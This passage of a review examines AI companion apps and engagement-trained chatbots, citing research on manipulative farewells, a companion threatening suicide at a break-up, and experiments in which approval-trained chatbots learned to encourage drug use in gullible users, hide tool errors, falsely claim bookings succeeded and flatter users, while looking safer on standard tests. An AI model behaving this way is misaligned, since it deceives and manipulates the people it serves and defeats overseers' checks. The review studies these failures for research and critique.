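The teaser is the most commercially worrying of these replies because it held people longest without measurably raising their intention to quit, although readers still rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tested farewells by counting minutes and cancellations would drop the grabbed-arm reply and keep the teaser. Users have some defence. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity had less effect on people when they saw a manipulative intention.

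### Companions that resist a break-up

Ending a relationship of several months is different from ending a chat with a stranger. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the app said it had missed her. When another interviewee tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI companion, it said it would kill itself if she left. She said she was now afraid to try such a relationship again.

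Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. The study had 16 participants, who chose which excerpts to share, so it can't show how common these patterns are. Its conclusion that companions are designed to hold on to users also goes further than its evidence, which records what chatbots wrote and not what companies planned. For example, a user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes of clinging behaviour, including training text with many jealous lovers, the wish to make characters believable, and training for engagement.

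Developers are still responsible for which model they use and how they test it. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as companions while another model, acting as the user, pressed them towards harmful behaviour such as manipulation and control. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, and users don't usually apply this kind of pressure, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The models also differed widely. At seven exchanges, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 5.4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. Most failures came after the first reply, which suggests that audits using only a few messages will miss some of them.

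### Do needy companions trigger the urge to give care?

Psychologists distinguish attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when distressed, from caregiving, which leads them to comfort others. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion apps can engage both. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and seems to abandon someone in need. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces the approach back to the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s that "died" if its owner neglected it.

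Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame at the thought of deleting a companion. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a small robot on if it objected fearfully to being switched off than if it made no objection. Many of those who left it on gave compassion as a reason.

The farewell experiment fits the hypothesis less well. Of the five manipulative replies, the one in which the companion pleaded need kept people in the chat for the shortest time, and guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected the result for guilt, since a single short chat creates little closeness. Their reasoning is plausible, although the robot seems to have aroused compassion without a long relationship. The hypothesis therefore still lacks a direct test on people attached to a companion.

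One of two predictions De Freitas proposes is that making people more attached to a companion should make its pleas of need more effective at keeping them from leaving. Researchers could randomly give some people a companion that remembers them and exchanges personal disclosures with them over several weeks, give others one that does neither, and then vary the companion's farewell message. If pleas of need worked no better on the attached group, that would be evidence against the prediction. Comparing pleas with teasers would also help show whether attachment strengthens pleas in particular or makes every kind of farewell harder to ignore.

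The other prediction is that feeling responsible for the AI partly explains why some people spend less time with other humans as they use a companion more. This should hold even after researchers account for how much comfort people seek from the AI. A survey alone couldn't settle this, because lonely people might both use companions more and feel more responsible for them. A better test would randomly assign people to a needy or a self-sufficient version of the same companion.

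If De Freitas is right, designers could keep the empathy and steady availability that help create attachment, and remove the simulated distress, guilt and restraint.

### Using the same features for the user's purposes

An AI companion can be warm without prolonging the conversation. The neutral reply in the Jessie experiment was warm, telling people to take care and wishing them "a calm and peaceful day", and they left after 16 seconds on average.

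Emotional design can calm and encourage people. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness in the short term more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, apparently because people felt heard. In a six-week trial, college students with a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students who were not assigned one, though the comparison can't show whether this was due to the app's emotional design or to having something new to try. Such benefits may not last. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who is autistic, said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He valued it partly because it described family troubles like his own, though these were fictional.

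Rehearsing a hard conversation requires simulated emotion. Someone who plans to tell a parent that they are leaving university learns little from a character that accepts the news cheerfully. A character that reacts with hurt or anger lets them practise staying calm and explaining themselves. The user chose the exercise, knows that the anger is an act, and can stop when they feel ready. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction.

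Memory and encouragement can similarly serve either purpose. Imagine a user who has spent half an hour rehearsing how to tell her sister that she can't host the family this year. She writes that she is going to bed. A companion built to lengthen sessions might reply:

> "Already? You were so brave tonight! There's something about your sister I think you should hear before you call her."

The same warmth could help her finish what she came to do:

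> "Goodnight. You were brave tonight, and you have your first sentence ready: you love having everyone, but this year you can't. I hope the call goes well."

Both replies praise her and use what the app has stored about her sister. The original creates a worry at bedtime that only more conversation can relieve. The point about her sister, if useful, could have come up during the rehearsal. The rewritten version repeats the sentence she worked on, contains no questions and lets her leave.

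A message's wording doesn't always show whether it helps the user. One companion told a student to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. Chen and Hiniker count this as coaxing, but a friend might say the same. Knox and colleagues even recommend a farewell in which the companion tells the user to enjoy time with friends and promises to be there afterwards. To find out whether such a message helps, a company would need to check whether people leave when they said they would, and whether they later think their return visits were worthwhile. If it compares the two bedtime replies only by session length, it will probably choose the one that keeps the user awake.

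## What do chatbots learn when they are rewarded for users' approval or time?

A chatbot can learn to flatter users or discourage them from leaving without anyone designing it to. Suppose a developer records which replies users answered and trains the chatbot to write more like them. If a few of those replies made users feel guilty about leaving, and those users stayed, the next version will use guilt a little more often, and the developer may never notice.

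### Chai's reward for continued conversation

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early system of this kind at Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai. Their chatbot was a fairly small language model that they had trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Instead of paying judges to compare replies, they took labels from the app's logs, which held 50 million partial conversations and a record of what each user did next. They tried three labels:

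- **Continuation:** a reply counts as good if the user sends at least one more message (in later versions, two).
- **No retry:** a reply counts as good if the user doesn't press the button that asks for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply counts as good if the user gives it enough stars.

A reward model learned to predict the label. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but each time a user wrote, it drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

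Under the continuation label, a reply counts as a success if the user sends another message, whatever the reason. The last reply in every conversation therefore counts as a failure, even if it was a kind goodbye to someone who had to go to work.

In live tests on random groups of users, a reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels made conversations 51% longer. Irvine and colleagues then followed separate groups of new users for thirty days. In this table, retention is the share of users who came back on day thirty, and all changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

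| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that most lengthened conversations improved retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between staying in a session and deciding to open the app again. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not really differ, but both are well above the first.

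Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. They didn't test whether the gains came from better stories or from making it harder for users to leave. There is some evidence against the second explanation. In a later audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how apps reply when users say goodbye, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any, but the company may have been using a different system by then.

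### Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at Meta, for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with paid annotators ranking replies by how engaging they were. Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on the public for seven days each, and seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

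Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7% of comparisons, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's, compared with the usual 50–65%. Yet active users used it 2.9% less, and its replies were full of emojis. Training had produced replies that the reward model scored too highly, as Goodhart's law would predict. The team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

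Meta, which openly aimed at engagement, also trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It decided against using either prediction directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help select training examples. One reason was that users' approval was too easy to game. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so the prediction favours flattery.

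### What happened when researchers rewarded approval directly

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, which were played by other language models. The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies with the best feedback and away from those with the worst.

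| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user in a therapy-like chat is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
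| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all of the situations.

In a further test of the therapy setting, only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This policy earns the most reward because only gameable users approve of such encouragement. The result also held when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

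A company that looked only at averages would probably miss this. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice).

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then began steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching. Letting the chatbot reason in writing before it replied almost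 never helped, because its reasoning usually justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

In these experiments, a language model simulated each user's approval from a description of what that user wanted, so the results show what training does with such feedback, not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues concede that the third situation is unrealistic, because it assumes that going ahead with the harmful act turns out well, but they answer that a small minority of such users would be enough. That seems right, but those users would also have to be recognisable from what they write and fairly consistent in what they reward. Running the therapy experiment on real people would mean encouraging some of them to take drugs. The nearest human evidence they cite is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's judgements taught models to mislead those people about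 factual and programming questions.

### Later experiments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with eleven models of different sizes, making half of the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting, but more in the advice and political settings.

To find out why larger models tended to do worse in the advice setting, the researchers changed the setting in steps. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed the tendency. When they also added notes about the user's vulnerability and removed differences in writing style, larger models were safer than smaller ones. Larger models seem better at responding to explicit warnings and at noticing from tone that a user wants validation.

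Their models were older and had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. When a second AI model scored the same replies, it agreed poorly with the one that had supplied the rewards, so simulated approval depends a good deal on which model plays the user. Their training method also compared only a few replies to the same message, so it could reinforce a harmful reply only if the chatbot already produced it fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-scoring replies from a much larger pool, which gives rare harmful replies more chance to be reinforced. The choice of training method may therefore matter as much as the choice of reward.

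A smaller result was that, in both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question earned more approval. Training on approval could therefore explain why companion apps often end on a question, even if no one instructed them to keep people talking.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models in persuasion, using the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users who picked the better of two messages. They used two training methods on each model and measured five kinds of harmful content. Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

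El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in social media posts, applies to only one model, Qwen, and starts from a low base, with the share rising from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. For the other model, Llama, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method. El and Zou also checked the sales task with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers therefore did reflect human taste to some extent, at least for product descriptions.

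*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found a milder effect in another experiment. The model's deception rate rose from 26.94% to 30.51% when biased users made up a tenth of the population, and to 33.52% when they made up half.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

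OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update it describes combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined many rewards, such as those for correctness and safety, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a reward changes the balance even if the others stay the same, as adding a term does in a feed's ranking formula.

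OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release, and its safety tests focused on malicious users. In a trial with a small number of real users, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied partly on the same kind of user approval that OpenAI had just added to the training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval through sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

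OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite volunteers to try some models early. It would also treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In that post, the company promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

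OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and neither post separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. The case is therefore better evidence that users' approval can help a sycophantic model pass testing than that approval made the model sycophantic.

### How sycophantic are models, and when do they become so?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question the usual view that training on people's preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Such models usually learn first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then from people's preferences. The table shows each model's sycophancy score, in per cent, after the imitation stage and for the finished model.

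| Model | Gives up a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 42.6 | 91.8 → 91.7 | 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 67.9 | 79.6 → 93.5 | 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.7 | 84.8 → 93.5 | 74.5 → 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo's large rise in agreement came mostly in a further stage of reinforcement learning. Even before they were trained on example answers, all three models agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between the two options.

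This makes it harder to attribute sycophancy to users' preferences, since developers choose the example answers. It doesn't rule out thumbs-up rewards as a cause, though. These three models learned from published data sets, not from their own users' reactions, so they provide little evidence about what happened to GPT-4o. They are also small, and larger commercial models may score quite differently.

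Sycophancy scores depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that simply asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks, and another that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Researchers also tend to use an AI judge without checking it against human opinion. Agreement isn't always a fault, because the user may be right, so it helps to compare AI systems with people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems endorsed users' actions, including unsafe or unethical ones, more often than humans did.

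Developers may also make models sycophantic without intending to. A 2026 Nature paper listed in *Pander Score* (2026) reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### When the system can change the person who rates it

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's tastes are fixed and that the chatbot learns to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when a system can also change those tastes.

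In a hypothetical example, a writer asks a chatbot for help with a novel over five turns. Honest criticism gets a rating of 1 each time, for a total of 5. Flattery gets 0 on the first turn, because the writer wanted criticism, but it makes the writer want praise, so it gets 2 on each later turn, for a total of 8. A system that maximises the sum of ratings as they come in will therefore flatter the writer.

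Suppose the writer would have rated every flattering turn 0 before their tastes changed, but would rate them all 2 when looking back afterwards. Honest help doesn't change the writer's tastes.

| Whose ratings count | Honest help | Flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The writer at each turn | 5 | 8 |
| The original writer, for all five turns | 5 | 0 |
| The writer at the end, for all five turns | 5 | 10 |

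The conversations are the same in every row. Carroll and colleagues call the three rules real-time, initial and final reward. A feed trained on clicks over time roughly follows the real-time reward rule. Training on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to final reward, because an answer may already have influenced the person judging it.

Optimising for the preferences a user started with can trap him in them, even though it looks safer. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences once, when he endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

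A good piano teacher could produce the same ratings. The pupil hates the first lesson, then comes to enjoy practice and rates every later lesson 2. Most people would welcome that change and object to the writer's, but a rule based only on ratings cannot distinguish them. Deciding which changes are legitimate requires some other standard, and ethicists discuss this problem under the name of adaptive preferences.

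Developers could avoid the problem by training a system to maximise only the next rating, provided that flattery is unwelcome at first. Over n turns, honest help earns n and flattery earns 2(n − 1), so honest help earns more over one turn, the two are equal at two, and flattery earns more from three onwards. Clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it and a longer-sighted one may not. Williams and colleagues produced their harmful chatbots using conversations of only one or two turns.

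Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One of their own proposals allows only behaviour that every version of the user would find at least as good as having no system. It would rule out the flattery if the original writer would rather have no chatbot than a flattering one. In some of their examples, though, the system could then take no action at all.

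This argument concerns which behaviour would earn more reward, and it doesn't show that present chatbots carry out long plans to change people. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than one or two steps did. Better training methods could remove that instability.

### What feedback is good for

Developers still need to hear from users, because paid judges and laboratory tests miss a lot. Meta found from real conversations that its characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. It collected examples and corrected a reward model that favoured English, which cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. Unnecessary refusals in response to users' messages also fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down for ChatGPT usually means something went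 wrong.

Complaints like these point to a specific fault that someone else can confirm. Praise is less informative, since people may give it for good advice or for being told what they hoped to hear. Chai's results are at least consistent with this. Avoiding replies that people rejected did more for retention than seeking replies that kept them talking.

Complaints can also be a misleading training signal if a system is rewarded for avoiding them. In the booking experiment, users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to hide the errors. A developer who investigated the same complaints would have found that the booking tool was broken.

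## What do AI companions do to the people who use them?

Training on approval or conversation time can make a chatbot warmer, more agreeable and quicker to ask questions. Researchers have to vary the warmth themselves to find out what this does to people, because people who seek out a warm chatbot may already differ from everyone else. The best evidence so far comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which did this in two trials with 3,534 British adults.

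### Varying the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues studied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning the humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest that encourage users to bond with a chatbot. They varied this behaviour with a steering vector, a direction that they add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of following them.

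A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the conversation so far into long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and about 16,000 examples, each containing a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They left the model as it was and trained a single extra list of numbers. Adding this list at one of the middle layers made the warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

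activity used = original activity + λ × steering vector

The trials used five doses, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The chatbot was coldest and most formal at −1, behaved as the ordinary model at 0, and was most relationship-seeking at 1.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose steadily with the strength of the steering, and the text stayed coherent. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, chatbots steered at λ = ±1.5 changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while chatbots given only written instructions changed by about four points.

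However, the vector also raised sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. People with the warmer chatbots probably got more agreement too, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between one session and four weeks are weaker evidence.

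The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones in the longer trial. Scores run from 0 to 100 except in the last two rows, which are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm doses compared with cold doses |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
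| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Believing that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

People found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank by 62% over the month. The warm chatbots became slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more, with the cold chatbots' gain accounting for a little over half of the narrowing. Developers who compare replies after a single interaction therefore measure the appeal of warmth near its peak.

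Appeal and attachment were both highest at λ = 0.5. The strongest dose put people off, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the unease that almost-human robots can cause. Users' tastes may therefore limit how far companies push warmth, but that limit is not very reassuring, because it would still allow the dose that produced the most attachment.

Commercial models have been moving towards that dose. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about as high as the steered chatbot would at λ = 0.28. These scores depend on one AI judge and on test prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out the behaviour, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

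After four weeks, emotional health (wellbeing, anxiety and depression) and social health (loneliness and social connection) did not differ discernibly between people given warm chatbots and those given cold ones. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough that an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. People felt better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.5 points more than after talking to a cold one, but this boost faded over the month.

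The randomised comparison shows that warmth brought no measurable health benefit, but it can't show whether people would have been better or worse off without a chatbot, because everyone in the longer trial used one. The closest available comparison is with people who had a single session. Those who discussed emotional matters for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who debated policy ended up slightly better off. Within the longer trial, where topics were assigned at random, the emotional health of the people who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations below that of the people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than direct harm.

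Memory, which some companion apps charge for, had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot. People did notice it, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 without it. Warm chatbots with no memory also gave people an impression of being remembered.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing a machine they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues argue that something similar, though milder, happened with the warm chatbots. Their appeal fell over the month while sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew. Excitement may also fade in a human friendship as attachment deepens, but friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas the people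 using these chatbots felt less understood as the weeks went by.

The researchers also looked for wanting in behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could leave at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. In the longer trial, 44% stayed. After a single session, the odds of staying were about half as high, so roughly 28% stayed. But on average the warm doses didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards.

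Kirk and colleagues then classified each person in the longer trial by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The worrying group is the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person ends up in this group. The estimate rose to one in every 11 when they compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to people who debated policy with a cold one.

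This classification seems to be the weakest part of the work. It counts the direction of each trend, however slight, and measures wanting by a single question about sadness. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is ending without craving it. The increased intention to seek AI companionship is more direct evidence of wanting, but it measures what people expected to do rather than what they did. The increase also did not appear in the single-session trial, where people answered the same question a month later.

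### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Kirk and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes a day with a chatbot they hadn't chosen. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked at people who used ChatGPT as they chose. The researchers used an automated system to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as affection or requests for support, and surveyed 4,076 users.

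Phang and colleagues found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users showed any given sign of emotional use rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore reveal little about the people for whom the chatbot matters most emotionally.

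The same team ran a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, compared with about 91% of those who started Kirk and colleagues' longer trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared consistently worse, whichever version they had.

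Phang and colleagues' summary of the trial linked voice to less loneliness and dependence than text, but that result came from adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. Participants chose how much to use it after being assigned a version, so comparing only those with equal usage can undo the balance that random assignment created. The unadjusted finding of no effect is safer to rely on.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, and also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Heavy use was linked to loneliness, but this may be because lonely people talked to the chatbot more.

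### People who choose companions

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, an app where people talk to user-created characters. Of these adults, 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. The study later appeared in Nature Human Behaviour.

Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation the researchers classified as companionship. A company that relied on users' stated purpose would miss much of this use.

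People who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing, which Zhang and colleagues measured with six questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The difference was −0.48, about as large as the −0.47 difference between single people and others in the same analysis. The association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions or from their chats.

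They report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. This is because more intensive use went with higher wellbeing among people with other purposes (a slope of 0.30), but not among those who mainly wanted companionship (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Intensive companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones. The pattern for confiding in the chatbot is more worrying. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, greater willingness to confide went with lower wellbeing, with a slope of about −0.30 by the same calculation. For both intensity and confiding, the difference in slopes between the two groups was not significant when the researchers used people's own descriptions to identify companionship.

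None of this shows that companions lower wellbeing. Use and wellbeing can be negatively correlated even if a companion helps everyone who uses it. Suppose 200 lonely people have a wellbeing score of 3, 800 others have a score of 5, and using a companion adds half a point. If 100 of the lonely people and 40 of the others use one, users average about 4.1 and non-users about 4.8.

| | Lonely people | Other people | Average wellbeing |
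| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use a companion | 100, each scoring 3.5 | 40, each scoring 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Don't use one | 100, each scoring 3 | 760, each scoring 5 | 4.8 |

The users score 0.7 lower on average because lonely people are more likely to want a companion. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. Statistical adjustment can remove some of this bias, but only the part caused by things the survey measured. Something the survey missed, such as a recent bereavement or break-up, could both lower someone's wellbeing and lead them to download the app.

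Zhang and colleagues state that they cannot establish cause, but their university, Stanford, was less careful. It wrote in *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* that people with few offline contacts "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they had no measurement of how lonely people were before they sought that support.

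A follow-up study partly fills this gap. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. After controlling for initial wellbeing, they found no direct link between how much people used the chatbots at the start and their later wellbeing. There was a small indirect link, because people who used chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of that association.

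This fits the idea that AI companions displace human company, but the indirect links were only about −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who had become depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

### Evidence that companions help

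Short experiments have more favourable results. De Freitas reports that the short-term relief from loneliness mentioned earlier was comparable to that from talking to a human stranger. Experiments lasting a week also found temporary relief. In another study he cites, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. However, the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favoured the human peers.

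Results from other groups vary. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. This is almost the opposite of the Character.AI result, and it is also only a correlation. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 people in total and found no significant reduction in loneliness. The estimate was compatible with anything from a very large benefit to considerable harm, and the review included robots as well as chatbots.

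*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, points out that evidence is stronger for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for companions. Results from a course of cognitive behavioural exercises don't show that an open-ended romance with a chatbot will help.

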